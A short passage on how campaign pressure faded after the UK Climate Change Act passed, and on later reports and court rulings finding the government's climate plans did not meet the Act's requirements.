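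Even a strong law can reduce the pressure that produced it. After the Climate Change Act passed, Friends of the Earth struggled to find another campaign that would keep its new recruits. Some staff wanted to help put the Act into practice, but the organisation turned to rainforests and food. Eight years after the Act passed, ClientEarth's *Mind the gap* found that governments had "dangerously neglected" it. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project later took ministers to court, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's climate plans didn't meet the Act's requirements.
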